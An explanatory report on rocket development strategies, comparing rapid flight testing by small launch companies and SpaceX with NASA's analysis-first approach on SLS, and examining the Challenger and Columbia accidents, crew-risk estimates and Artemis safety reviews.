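ABL's first RS1 rocket flew for 11 seconds on 10 January 2023 before all nine first-stage engines shut down together. It fell back on its pad in Alaska with nearly all its propellant aboard. ABL concluded that a fire in the engine bay had burned through the wiring. Much the same happened to the first N1 and, three months after the RS1 flight, to the first Starship. In July 2024 a fire during a static-fire test destroyed the second RS1. That November ABL left the commercial launch business to work on missile defence, and in 2025 it renamed itself Long Wall.

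### Firefly, still flying

Firefly Aerospace's predecessor went bankrupt in 2017 without launching anything, and an investor bought its assets. The first Alpha rocket lost an engine 15 seconds into its flight in September 2021. Asianet Newsable's *Firefly's Alpha Rocket Returns To Orbit Successfully* (2026) counts the 2022 flight as a success because it reached orbit, but the orbit was so low that the satellites fell back within days. Flights in 2023 and 2024 delivered their satellites, but one between them also fell short. In April 2025 the first stage broke up just after separation and damaged the second stage's engine, causing the loss of a Lockheed Martin satellite.

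That September the next first stage exploded on a test stand. Firefly blamed "a process error" in assembly that left a tiny amount of hydrocarbon contamination, according to *Firefly Aerospace's Alpha rocket reaches orbit* (Dinner, 2026). Oil or grease can ignite on contact with pure oxygen. The company then took the customer's satellite off the seventh flight and made the flight a test, which limited the potential loss from another failure. The flight succeeded on 11 March 2026. Firefly Aerospace (2026) reported that it had also tested new electronics and heat protection planned for the next version, Block II. This approach is more cautious than SpaceX's wholesale switch to Version 3 of Starship, because fewer new parts will fly for the first time together.

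Block II's debut has still slipped. In August 2026, Spaceflight Now's *Firefly Aerospace pushes debut of Alpha Block 2 rocket* (2026) reported a delay to the fourth quarter, and in November, Griffith's *Firefly Aerospace Grows Q3 Revenue 259%* (2026) reported a further delay to 2027.

Firefly can afford the wait because it raised $868 million on the stock market in August 2025, a month before the explosion. Its third-quarter revenue more than tripled to $110.7 million, which Jspace News' *Firefly Aerospace's third-quarter revenue more than triples* (2026) attributes to spacecraft and defence software, but the company still lost $94.2 million in the quarter. Firefly has also kept its customers. The Japanese radar-satellite company Synspective has booked up to ten Alpha launches through 2030 (Aviation Week's *Firefly To Provide 10 Alpha Launches For Japan’s Synspective*, 2026).

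### Falcon 1 and Electron

SpaceX first launched the Falcon 1 in March 2006 from an island in the Pacific. A corroded nut let fuel leak, and a fire stopped the engine after about half a minute. In March 2007 the rocket reached space, but propellant sloshing in the second stage made it unstable. In August 2008 the first stage bumped into the second just after separation. SpaceX had fitted a new engine that cooled its walls with fuel, and the leftover fuel gave a slight push after shutdown. Air pressure had masked this push in tests at sea level. The engineers lengthened the pause before separation and launched again eight weeks later, on 28 September 2008, and the rocket reached orbit.

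Musk had budgeted for three launches, and SpaceX had little money left for the fourth. In December 2008 NASA gave the company a $1.6 billion contract to carry cargo to the International Space Station. The Falcon 1 flew only once more and never established a long record of reliability. Its main value was keeping SpaceX in business until the Falcon 9.

Rocket Lab's record looks different. Its first Electron reached space in May 2017, and safety officers ended the flight only because ground equipment had lost the data link. The second reached orbit in January 2018. After each of its three later failures, the company flew again within three months. It completed its 100th Electron launch on 14 November (Rocket Lab, 2026).

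Rocket Lab tries to find faults on the ground, so it is not a good example of learning by losing vehicles in flight. In Spaceflight Now's *Rocket Lab announces five-launch Neutron deal* (2026), Rocket Lab's chief executive, Peter Beck, describes tests of stage separation for the larger Neutron rocket under abnormal conditions. He said anything that broke on the stand from then on would be "completely intentional". Some earlier damage was unintentional. A Neutron tank burst in January 2026 because of a manufacturing defect in a joint, and Asianet Newsable's *RKLB Stock Eyes Best Week In A Month* (2026) reports that air pockets in the carbon-fibre dome of another tank caused the latest delay. In October Rocket Lab moved Neutron's first flight, once planned for 2024, to 2027.

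### What stopped the learning

The launch records alone do not show that long gaps between flights kept rockets from becoming reliable. Falcon 1's first four launches averaged ten months apart, and Firefly's first seven averaged nine. Virgin Orbit launched about every six months, and Astra nearly twice as often. The N1 was the slowest, at 15 months between launches.

Gaps between flights still matter, because companies keep paying salaries while nothing flies. In Asianet Newsable's *Why Peter Beck Thinks Rocket Lab Can Become ‘Really, Really Big’* (2026), Beck says it would be "really bad" to fly Neutron once and then wait two years. He would rather investors asked when the tenth rocket will be on the pad.

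Falcon 1 failed three times for three different reasons, so a new fault on each flight does not distinguish the programs that succeeded from those that failed either. Repairs of known faults usually held, but programs differed in how much work each repair took and how many faults remained. SpaceX fixed the stage collision by changing one delay. The N1's engineers needed new engines and a rebuilt pad, and they never learned for certain what had destroyed the second rocket.

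Money explains more of these outcomes. Virgin Orbit ran out of money even though most of its flights were succeeding, while Firefly's other businesses and stock sale carried it through two rocket losses in five months. ABL and Astra also faced a worse market than Falcon 1 had. In 2021 SpaceX began regular shared launches for small satellites on the Falcon 9 at about $5,000 per kilogram, while Kemp puts the going rate for small rockets at $25,000 to $35,000. Customers who need a particular orbit or date may still pay for a dedicated launch, as Electron's do, but there is less room for a newcomer that is still learning. The N1 did not depend on customers, but after the American Moon landing in 1969 the Soviet Union could no longer use it to get there first.

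### Judging the method by its winners

The case for rapid iteration rests heavily on SpaceX, which people study because it succeeded. This is survivorship bias, judging a method only by the cases that lasted. Suppose the fourth Falcon 1 had an even chance of reaching orbit. Of two equally skilled companies using the same method, one would then probably have closed in 2008, and few people would now cite it. Analysis-first development has the same problem, because companies that spent all their money on studies and ground tests left no flights to count.

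A fair comparison would include every organisation that set out to build an orbital rocket in a given period, even those that closed before launching. Researchers would classify each one's method from its early plans and spending, before looking at the outcome. They would then follow them all for the same number of years and record the money spent and the time taken to reach, say, ten successes in a row. They would also have to allow for funding and experience, because a rich company can survive a poor method.

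Comparing the two methods would take a large sample. If 30 percent of developers succeeded with one method and 50 percent with the other, researchers would need about 93 developers in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the rates were 20 and 60 percent, they would need about 23 in each group. Even that smaller sample would be hard to assemble, since most programmes mix the two methods.

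No published study seems to have such a sample. The closest to a full list is a regular survey of small launch vehicles by Carlos Niederstrasser, an engineer at Northrop Grumman. It has tracked well over 100 projects, most of which never flew, but it records their status, not how they were developed. Cross and Vesely left out inexperienced builders, and GAO chose its 14 companies because they had done well.

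Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai's *Failing to Learn?* (2010), a statistical study of organisations that launch orbital rockets, found that these organisations improved more after failures than after successes, and that what they learned from failure lasted longer. This supports the idea that organisations learn from failure. However, an organisation that goes bankrupt after a failure makes no later launches, so its lack of improvement is missing from the data. Most of the failures the study covers were also unplanned, and it does not test whether a developer should accept more failures in order to learn faster.

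## The Space Launch System: analysis before flight

The Saturn V and the Soviet N1, the Moon rockets of the 1960s, both flew with live upper stages from their first launch. NASA had fired every stage of the Saturn V on a test stand beforehand, but the N1's complete first stage had never been fired, and only the Saturn V reached orbit. NASA followed the Saturn V's example with its current Moon rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS). SLS flew successfully in November 2022 and April 2026, its only two flights so far, but the first came about five years late, and NASA's auditors put the cost of each launch above $4 billion.

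### All-up testing on the Saturn V

Wernher von Braun's team at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center planned to fly the Saturn V's first stage under dummy upper stages, then replace the dummies with live stages one at a time. In late 1963 George Mueller, who headed NASA's human spaceflight office, overruled them. He ordered all-up testing, in which every stage is live on the first flight.

If each of three stages has a 90 percent chance of working, an all-up flight succeeds completely 73 percent of the time. It yields data on the second stage 90 percent of the time, which a flight with dummy upper stages never does. But a first-stage failure also destroys working upper stages. Mueller accepted this risk because NASA planned to test each stage heavily on the ground and had to reach the Moon by the end of the decade.

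The first Saturn V flew successfully on 9 November 1967. On the second flight, in April 1968, the rocket shook lengthwise, two second-stage engines stopped early, and the third stage failed to restart in orbit. Engineers traced the first engine failure to a small fuel line feeding the igniter. In ground tests, air had condensed on the cold line and damped its vibration, but in a vacuum nothing condensed and the line shook until it broke. Crossed wires then sent the command to cut off that engine's oxygen to a healthy engine, shutting it down. Engineers reproduced the break in a vacuum chamber and replaced the line's flexible section with rigid pipe. The next Saturn V carried three astronauts around the Moon that December.

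### Building from Shuttle parts

In 2010 Congress ordered NASA to build SLS, using parts, contracts and workers from the Space Shuttle and its cancelled successor where practicable. The core stage is as wide as the Shuttle's external tank and has four RS-25s, the Shuttle's main engines. Two solid boosters, each with one more segment than the Shuttle's, stand beside it, and the upper stage comes from the Delta IV rocket. With the Orion crew capsule on top, SLS stands 98 metres tall and weighs 2,600 tonnes, according to Space.com's *NASA's Artemis 3 rocket is taking shape for 2027 launch* (2026).

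Using proven parts gave engineers decades of flight data but did not make the rocket cheap. The Shuttle returned with its engines, while SLS drops four of them in the ocean on every flight. An audit by NASA's Office of Inspector General (NASA OIG, 2023) found that the booster and engine contracts were about $6 billion over NASA's original projections.

### From reviews to a broken tank

NASA divides a project into phases, and senior officials must approve each one. GAO's yearly assessment of the agency's major projects, *NASA* (2026), describes the sequence. Early reviews settle the concept and the requirements. After the preliminary design review, NASA commits to a cost and a launch date. A critical design review then checks that the design is stable enough to build. Later reviews check that the parts are ready to assemble and that the finished system is ready to operate. If NASA expects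 development costs to exceed the commitment by 15 percent, or a milestone to slip by six months, it must report to Congress.

Between reviews, engineers calculate the loads the rocket will face in flight. They divide a tank into many small pieces in a computer model and work out how far each one stretches and bends. Boeing, which makes the core stage, built full-size copies of the stage's main sections to check the model. At Marshall, hydraulic cylinders pushed and pulled on them while sensors measured the strain.

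On 5 December 2019 engineers deliberately broke the test copy of the hydrogen tank. Over five hours they raised the load to more than 260 percent of what they expected in flight. The tank began to buckle where Boeing's analysts had predicted, at a load within 3 percent of their figure, and then tore open.

SpaceX burst its early Starship tanks mainly to find out how strong they were, whereas Boeing's analysts predicted their tank's strength before the test. Because the prediction was accurate, engineers had good reason to trust the model for untested loads and for later tanks of the same design. Testing one tank cannot show how much strength varies from weld to weld, so inspectors still have to check each new tank. The result also suggests the tank was somewhat heavier than necessary, since the usual safety factor for crewed rockets is 1.4. But a tank must survive several kinds of load, and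 the one that broke this tank may not have determined its thickness.

### Firing the core stage

NASA then tested the first complete core stage at its Stennis Space Center in Mississippi, in a series of eight tests called the Green Run. This stage would also fly, so engineers had to avoid breaking it.

In the last of the eight tests, on 16 January 2021, NASA planned to fire all four engines for about 500 seconds, but they shut down after 67.2 seconds. According to NASA's explanation, reported in OKDiario's *Cuatro motores, 8 minutos y 19 segundos y anclado al suelo*, the computers stopped the test because hydraulic readings for engine 2 crossed a limit while the engines were swivelling. NASA had set that limit conservatively, for ground tests only. In flight, the rocket would have continued on its other power units.

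NASA and Boeing decided to repeat the firing. A faulty oxygen valve delayed the second firing by about three more weeks, and on 18 March the engines ran for 499.6 seconds. The first firing had therefore revealed little about the rocket's weaknesses, but the low limit made sense for a stage that NASA could not quickly replace.

### Leaks on the pad and a surprise on the way home

The Green Run tested the stage using a test stand's plumbing. At Kennedy Space Center in Florida, SLS had to be fuelled through the connections on its own launch platform, which leaked hydrogen. Hydrogen is liquid only below about minus 253 °C, and its tiny molecules escape through gaps too small for other propellants to leak through. Engineers dealt with leaks during practice countdowns in the spring and summer of 2022. An engine-cooling problem stopped a launch attempt on 29 August, and a large leak stopped another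 on 3 September. Engineers then replaced seals and loaded the tanks more gently. Two hurricanes added to the delay.

Artemis I, the first flight, lifted off on 16 November 2022 without a crew. SLS put Orion within a few kilometres of its planned orbit, and the capsule flew around the Moon and splashed down safely after 25 days. The launch also wrecked the elevator doors on the launch platform.

Orion's heat shield had lost charred material in more than 100 places, though models had predicted even wear. The shield consists of blocks of Avcoat, which carries heat away as it slowly burns. Orion dipped into the atmosphere, rose and dipped again. Between the dips, heat already inside the Avcoat kept producing gas, but the outer char was too dense to let it out, so pressure cracked the char and pieces broke off. Ground tests had heated samples more strongly, which made the char porous enough for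 gas to escape. An Orion flight in 2014 had not exposed the fault either, because that capsule flew slower and its shield was built differently.

NASA took two years to find and announce the cause. It judged that a crew would have been safe, because the cabin had stayed at a normal temperature. The shield for the next flight was already on its capsule, and NASA kept it but changed the return path.

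### Artemis II and the position in December 2026

Hydrogen leaked again during a practice countdown in February 2026. Engineers then had to roll the rocket back to its assembly building because a dislodged seal was disrupting the flow of helium, according to NASASpaceFlight's *NASA's Artemis 'Course Correction' Boosts Moonward Momentum* (2026). NASA administrator Jared Isaacman blamed long gaps between missions for such recurring problems, the Bangladeshi news agency UNB reported. His explanation is plausible, since crews that fuel a rocket every three years get little practice.

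Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 with four astronauts, who flew around the Moon and returned safely after ten days. More than 40 months had passed since Artemis I. NASA had planned some of that gap, because Artemis II reused Orion components from the first flight. Paul Martin, then NASA's inspector general, told Congress in March 2022 that this reuse would push the second flight to mid-2024 at the earliest.

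SLS had not flown again by early December 2026. Its next flight will be Artemis III, the docking test in Earth orbit, which NASA had once planned as a Moon landing. Technicians joined the rocket's core stage to its boosters in late October (Fairley, 2026, *Artemis III SLS Core Stage Joins Boosters at Kennedy*). NASA was considering a tanking test at the end of the year and a launch in summer 2027 (Aerospace America, 2026, *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III*), but it had not set a firm launch date (Wall, 2026, *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight*).

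Artemis III will fly with an inert spacer in place of its upper stage, so it will not be an all-up test. The spacer will have the same size and mass as the stage, according to Ars Technica's *NASA provides some details about Artemis III, but hard decisions remain* (2026). NASA has only one upper stage of the current type left and wants to save it for Artemis IV, the landing mission in 2028. NASA also plans to try an upgraded heat shield on Artemis III. Orion will return from low orbit at about 7.8 kilometres per second, compared with 11 from the Moon. If heating rises with the cube of speed, the shield will face only about a third of the heating rate that it must survive a year later.

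### Schedule and cost

| Event | Early plan | Formal commitment | Actual or current date |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flight | End of 2017 | November 2018 | 16 November 2022 |
| First flight with a crew | 2021 | April 2023 | 1 April 2026 |
| First Artemis landing with a crew | 2024 | None | Planned for 2028 |

NASA had spent $23.8 billion on SLS by the end of 2022, according to its Office of Inspector General. George Scott of that office, testifying to Congress, put the cost of developing SLS, Orion and their ground systems at $42 billion. He estimated that each of the first four launches would cost at least another $4.2 billion.

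An earlier audit, NASA OIG's *NASA's Management of the Artemis Missions*, had estimated a cost of $4.1 billion per launch, with about $2.2 billion for the rocket, $1.3 billion for Orion and its European-built service module, and $0.6 billion for ground systems. John Honeycutt, NASA's SLS manager, disputed the estimate, and NASA Watch's *Does Anyone Know What a SLS Launch Actually Costs* (2022) asked how he could do so without knowing the real figure. Outsiders still have little to check the estimate against because NASA has not made a full cost estimate for Artemis III, as GAO noted in its latest list of priority recommendations.

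If development costs are shared equally, the average cost per flight after n flights, in billions of dollars, is

4.2 + 42/n

That comes to about $25 billion after two flights and $8.4 billion after ten.

### Why a costly rocket has to work

For a vehicle that costs $4.1 billion, cutting the chance of failure by one percentage point saves $41 million on average in hardware and launch costs alone. For a $100 million prototype, the same improvement saves $1 million. NASA can therefore justify far more analysis, inspection and testing than SpaceX can for an early Starship. That work makes each rocket more expensive, which raises the cost of a failure and makes even more checking seem worthwhile.

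Checking also takes time, and flying less often further raises the cost of each flight. Suppose that factories, engineers and launch crews cost $2 billion a year whether or not anything flies, and that each rocket adds $1 billion. Each flight then costs $7 billion if SLS flies every three years, but about $2.7 billion if it flies every ten months, which is roughly the interval Isaacman wants. In February 2026 he called the previous plan "not a path to success" and cancelled a more powerful version of SLS so that the factories could keep building nearly identical rockets.

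### The case for NASA's approach

SLS's two successful flights are weak evidence that analysis made the rocket reliable, even though the first sent a capsule around the Moon and Starship did not reach orbit until its fourteenth flight. If SLS had a one in ten chance of failing each time, close to the rate Cross and Vesely found for experienced builders' early flights, both flights would succeed 81 percent of the time. The engineers' confidence rests mostly on the ground tests and the long history of the Shuttle parts. NASA still test-fires every RS-25 before it flies.

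NASA also wanted astronauts on the second flight, so it could not plan to lose several rockets first. It had no spares, so losing a rocket would have meant waiting for the next core stage.

Defenders of the approach add that a public explosion could have ended the programme's funding, since Congress votes on NASA's budget every year. Congress kept funding SLS through years of delays and cost overruns, but the rocket has never exploded, so nobody knows how lawmakers would have reacted.

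### What the method caused and what contracts and politics caused

SLS was tied to Shuttle hardware and suppliers by Congress, not by the engineers' preference for analysis. In 2015 Congress also directed NASA to design a more powerful upper stage. By the time NASA stopped that work in 2026, Boeing's contract had grown from $962 million to almost $2 billion, according to NASA OIG's *NASA's Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026). The contract was cost-plus, meaning the government reimbursed Boeing's costs and paid a fee on top. NASA had rated Boeing's performance "unsatisfactory", and Flying's *NASA Investigation Finds Boeing Hindering Americans' Return to Moon* reports that an earlier audit blamed poor management, weak quality control and inexperienced workers.

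The auditors found similar trouble with a second launch platform, meant for the bigger rocket. Bechtel, its builder, underestimated the job, and NASA had to cover the difference under a cost-plus contract. The price rose from $383 million to almost $1.6 billion. NASA had awarded the contract before finishing the requirements for the upper stage the platform would serve, although the first rule of analysis-first development is to settle requirements first.

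Fixed-price contracts did not solve these problems either. NASA bought a module for Gateway, its planned station in lunar orbit, at a fixed price and set a launch date that, according to its own analyses, it had less than a 1 percent chance of meeting. It later switched that contract to cost-plus as well.

NASA's other projects also suggest that reviews and baselines do not by themselves produce huge overruns. GAO counted 18 major projects in development in 2026. Only three reported cost overruns in the past year, and Orion accounted for almost three quarters of the portfolio's cumulative overrun of nearly $4.7 billion. But most of the others are smaller and carry no crew, and the cumulative total leaves out projects that had already finished development.

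The method does create extra work when plans change. NASA now wants Starship to push Orion towards the Moon, with the two docked nose to nose. According to UA.News' *NASA prepares Orion for new Moon flight profile*, which summarizes an Ars Technica report, Orion would travel backwards. It would experience up to 1 g in the opposite direction from the one its designers expected, instead of 0.15 g at most. Engineers have to recertify the structure for those loads, and Airbus is modifying the service module's fuel tanks because the propellant would settle at the wrong end.

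## Risk to crews: NASA after Challenger and Columbia, and commercial spaceflight

Engineers have to recertify Orion to ride backwards because astronauts will be inside. The breakups of the Space Shuttles Challenger in January 1986 and Columbia in February 2003 killed 14 astronauts and strongly influenced NASA's current rules for flying people. Before each accident, shuttles had returned with the same kind of damage, and managers had taken each safe return as evidence that the damage was tolerable.

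### Challenger's seals

The Shuttle's two solid boosters were made of segments, and every joint between segments had two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, to keep the burning gas inside. On 28 January 1986 the seals in a joint of Challenger's right booster failed, and the vehicle broke up 73 seconds after liftoff. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, found no evidence that any other part of the Shuttle had contributed.

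The first warning came in 1977, before the Shuttle had flown, when Thiokol, the boosters' manufacturer, pressurized a motor case with water. The joint opened, although Thiokol's analysis had predicted that it would close. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center wanted a redesign, but Thiokol thought the effect harmless. On the second Shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas reached the O-rings, which nobody had expected, and eroded a primary ring to a depth of 1.3 millimetres.

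By 1984 managers justified flying with eroded rings by citing a Thiokol calculation that gas could remove at most 2.3 millimetres, and a laboratory test in which a ring with 2.4 millimetres missing still sealed. In April 1985 a ring in a nozzle joint, at the rear of a booster, lost 4.3 millimetres. It had never sealed, a case the calculation did not cover. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which was meant to stop flights until someone had dealt with the problem, and then waived it for six flights in a row. Challenger's last flight had no recorded waiver because staff had marked the problem closed by mistake.

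NASA's inspection of the seals added to the damage. Technicians pumped air between the two rings, which blew holes in a protective putty, and the holes focused hot gas on the primary ring. As technicians raised the pressure in steps from about 3.5 to 14 bar, the share of flights with nozzle-joint damage rose from 12 to 56 and then 88 percent. NASA and Thiokol knew this but kept the higher pressure, because at lower pressure the putty could hide a ring that was not sealing.

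Cold made the rubber O-rings slow to spring back. In Thiokol's bench tests, a ring at 38 °C stayed in contact with a metal surface that moved away from it. At 24 °C it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 10 °C it had not regained contact after ten minutes. On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 12 °C, the lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, company executives and Marshall's project managers rejected calls for a delay. The joint was just below freezing at liftoff.

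The night before Challenger's launch, managers looked at the temperatures of only the flights with damaged O-rings and saw no pattern. The Presidential Commission later included the undamaged flights and found that O-rings had been damaged on all four flights at 17 °C or colder, but on only three of the 20 at 19 °C or warmer. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven with damage would have been about one in 300.

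Some officials had called the erosion reassuring and claimed a safety factor of three, because it reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in a test. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, rejected this reasoning in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He compared the ring to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge is still standing, but it has no safety factor, because its designers did not mean the beam to crack at all.

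### Columbia's foam

Insulating foam covered the Shuttle's external tank. NASA's original requirements barred the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the crew, but it shed debris from the start. After the first flight, in 1981, technicians had to replace 300 of the tiles that protected the orbiter from the heat of reentry. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found photographic evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 flights with pictures. Managers gradually reclassified debris strikes on the orbiter as a maintenance matter.

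On 16 January 2003, a large piece of foam broke off the external tank during launch and struck Columbia's left wing, making a hole that let in hot gas during the return to Earth. The foam came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge shaped by hand where the front of the orbiter was attached to the tank. Foam had come off this part of the tank on at least six earlier flights, most recently in October 2002, when a piece gouged a booster. After that flight, managers declined to record the loss as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required a resolution before the next launch.

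NASA's written rationale for continuing to fly was that foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights, the ramp's design had not changed, and experienced people applied the foam. The design had in fact changed. NASA's safety office reported a 99 percent chance that no foam would come off that area, but the board found that the left ramp had lost foam on about one flight in ten.

To judge how dangerous a piece from that ramp was, managers also needed to count only the flights on which one came off, not all 112. Six such flights without a disaster are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a chance as high as 39 percent that each piece would destroy the orbiter.

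Atlantis had a closer call in December 1988, on the second flight after Challenger. Debris from a booster's nose cap left 707 marks on the orbiter and knocked off a tile. A thick aluminium plate happened to lie underneath, and the commander, Robert Gibson, later told the board that without it the heat might have burned through. Mission Control had ordered the crew to inspect the damage with a camera, whereas in 2003 managers declined to request pictures of Columbia in orbit.

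### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this pattern "the normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that NASA's managers had not knowingly gambled with lives. Each time the O-rings came back damaged, engineers and managers analysed the damage, judged it acceptable and wrote down why. That judgement became the standard for the next flight, so the damage they accepted could go far beyond what the original design allowed without anyone breaking a rule.

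Charles Perrow, another sociologist who studied accidents, objected that Vaughan attributed to culture what was really an exercise of power, in which managers overruled engineers. The commission's record has support for both accounts, but Vaughan's fits the first years better and Perrow's fits the last months better. Thiokol's own staff helped to write the early justifications, and they concluded in one review that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". By mid-1985, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly was warning his managers in writing of a possible loss of life. When Brian Russell, also of Thiokol, was asked why he had proposed in December 1985 to close the erosion problem while engineers were still working on it, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it."

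A flight that survives a fault gives engineers much the same evidence as one that does not, often in better condition. NASA recovered the shuttle's boosters from the sea, so technicians could measure every O-ring. To learn from this evidence, NASA would have had to find out how the joint sealed, change it and test the change. Shuttle managers instead counted flights with burned seals as successes. SpaceX could not count a landing as a success when a Falcon 9 stage exploded on a ship, so it had to look for the cause.

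### Technical authority and reviews

NASA grounded the Shuttle for 32 months after Challenger, redesigned the joint with a third O-ring and heaters, and set up a safety office at headquarters. The agency already had many layers of review before the accident. In February 1985, an 18-page analysis of O-ring damage passed up through them and reached the top as a single chart that did not mention temperature. The Presidential Commission was surprised that nobody had invited a safety engineer to the teleconference on the eve of the launch.

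The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's organizational system had contributed to both losses. According to Warwick in FlightGlobal, it made 29 recommendations, 15 of them to be carried out before the Shuttle flew again. One was to create an independent technical authority, a group of engineers outside the programme who control the technical requirements and decide on waivers. Under such a system, Mulloy could not have waived his own constraint. NASA adopted the idea, but this did not by itself make the hardware safe. When the Shuttle returned to flight in July 2005, the tank again shed a large piece of foam, which missed the orbiter, and NASA stopped flying for another year.

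The pressures that preceded the Challenger and Columbia accidents have also returned. NASA's investigators concluded that its commercial crew programme had put "provider success over technical rigor" in overseeing Boeing's Starliner capsule, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026).

### The loss-of-crew number

NASA's contracts also required SpaceX and Boeing to show that the probability of losing a crew was no worse than 1 in 270 for a mission of about seven months to the International Space Station. Before the first crewed flights, NASA estimated this probability at 1 in 276 for SpaceX's Crew Dragon and 1 in 295 for Boeing's Starliner.

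Analysts build such a number much as they calculate expected casualties on the ground. They multiply the chance of each dangerous event by the chance that the crew does not survive it, then add up the results. These inputs are invented:

| Event | Chance per mission | Chance the crew dies if it happens | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket fails during ascent | 1 in 100 | 5% | 0.0005 |
| Space debris damages the docked capsule | 1 in 100 | 20% | 0.0020 |
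| Heat shield or parachutes fail | 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 0.0010 |
| **Total** | | | **0.0035, or 1 in 286** |

This capsule passes, but it would fail if its escape system worked 80 percent of the time instead of 95, because the total would rise to 0.005, or 1 in 200. The result depends on inputs that engineers can test only a few times, so the gap between 1 in 276 and 1 in 295 is far too small to show which capsule is safer.

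The Shuttle's history shows how wrong risk estimates can be. Working engineers told Feynman that the chance of losing a Shuttle was roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA lost two in 135 flights. The chance of at least two losses in that many flights was 39 percent by the engineers' estimate and about one in a million by the managers'. Estimates of the chance of a main engine failure ranged from 1 or 2 in 100, from an independent consultant, to 1 in 100,000. Shortly before the programme ended in 2011, NASA analysts recalculated the risk of the earliest flights as about 1 in 10.

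Such a calculation, like the estimates for new rockets that Cross and Vesely examined, tends to leave out design errors, and it does not account for managers who ignore warnings. Flight experience cannot quickly make up for these omissions, because confirming a risk of 1 in 270 at 95 percent confidence would take about 800 flights without a loss. By February 2026 Crew Dragon had carried only 20 crews to orbit, with no deaths. The calculated number is still useful for finding the largest contributor to the risk and for comparing two versions of one design.

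### Crew Dragon

SpaceX kept breaking hardware under these rules, but without people aboard. In March 2019 a Crew Dragon flew to the station and back empty. On 20 April the same capsule exploded on a stand in Florida, moments before engineers were due to fire its escape engines. Liquid oxidizer had leaked past a valve into the helium lines. When the system was pressurized, the helium drove the liquid into a titanium valve hard enough to ignite it. SpaceX replaced the valves with discs that stay sealed until pressure bursts them. The explosion was an accident, but it exposed a fault that could have killed a crew during an escape.

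On 19 January 2020 SpaceX sacrificed a Falcon 9 to test Crew Dragon's escape system. About 85 seconds after liftoff, near the point of greatest aerodynamic stress, the empty capsule fired its escape engines and pulled away. The rocket broke up, as SpaceX had expected, and the capsule parachuted into the Atlantic. The booster was on its fourth flight and the second stage had no working engine, so the test cost much less than a new rocket.

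NASA also made SpaceX stop changing the Falcon 9, which it had altered almost continuously. The seven launches that NASA required with the redesigned helium bottle had to use the version of the rocket meant for astronauts, and SpaceX made them on missions for other customers. They ensured that the crew would ride a design whose parts had flown together before, though seven successes proved little about reliability. Two astronauts launched on 30 May 2020.

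### Faster, better, cheaper

NASA had accepted more failures once before, on missions without crews. Daniel Goldin, its administrator from 1992 to 2001, promoted "faster, better, cheaper", a policy of launching many small robotic spacecraft instead of a few expensive ones. By the usual count, ten of 16 such missions succeeded, and all 16 together cost less than the Cassini mission to Saturn. The best known of the 16, Mars Pathfinder, landed in 1997.

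Then NASA lost two Mars missions in 1999. Mars Climate Orbiter flew too low in September because one program reported thruster impulse in pound-force seconds and another read the numbers as newton-seconds, which are 4.45 times smaller. Testing the two programs together on the ground could have caught the error. NASA lost contact with Mars Polar Lander that December. Investigators thought its computer had probably mistaken the jolt of the legs unfolding for touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres up. They could not confirm this because the project had left out descent telemetry to save money.

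A review led by Thomas Young found that Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander were underfunded by at least 30 percent. Accepting some losses was defensible, because if a $150 million spacecraft works 62 percent of the time, each success costs about $240 million, still far less than a flagship mission. But launch opportunities to Mars come only every 26 months, and NASA had saved money on the instruments that would have let it learn from a loss. NASA cancelled the lander planned for 2001.

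### Astronauts on Starship

NASA now has to decide how much testing SpaceX's lunar lander needs before it carries people. In February 2026 the agency's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel rated the planned Moon landing on Artemis III a high risk. *NASA Safety Panel Warns of “High Risk” for Artemis III* lists the "firsts" the mission would have combined, including the first use of the lander, new spacesuits and refuelling in space. The panel also doubted that a ship six times taller than it is wide could land safely on rough polar ground. It accepted that launching Starlink satellites would make Starship more reliable, but not that those launches would prepare the lander version.

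Two days later Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, changed Artemis III to a docking test in Earth orbit. The flight would now attempt fewer things for the first time, and the panel welcomed the change. Isaacman still wants to land astronauts on the Moon in 2028, before President Trump leaves office and before China lands its own.

The panel has shifted its concern to that landing, now planned for Artemis IV. Smith (2026), in *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO*, reports that the panel will formally recommend re-examining the mission's objectives and possibly its design. NASA requires one uncrewed landing first, planned for late 2027. The lander must restart its engine afterward but does not have to return to lunar orbit. One success would be weak evidence that the next landing will work. Apollo 11 landed without an uncrewed trial landing, but astronauts had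 flown the lunar module in Earth orbit and then in lunar orbit.

NASA's inspector general raised similar objections, according to *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS, Raises Concerns About Crew*. The crew would live about 35 metres above the ground and have no way back in if the elevator failed. NASA does not require a means of rescuing them in space. SpaceX and NASA also disagree about whether the lander meets the rule that astronauts must be able to fly it by hand. NASA waived that rule for Crew Dragon, but by then SpaceX had flown the cargo version for years.

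The panel is also worried about flights to low Earth orbit, because SpaceX is phasing out the Falcon rockets and Dragon capsules that astronauts now use. If Starship replaces them, crews will move from a rocket that has flown hundreds of times to a vehicle that, by early December 2026, had flown 15 times and returned a ship from orbit to its launch site once.

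## Boeing's Starliner

NASA hired two companies to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, so that a fault in one capsule would not leave the agency without a way to get there. SpaceX's Crew Dragon has carried crews since 2020. Boeing's Starliner has carried astronauts once, in June 2024, and returned to Earth without them.

### A fixed price and few flights

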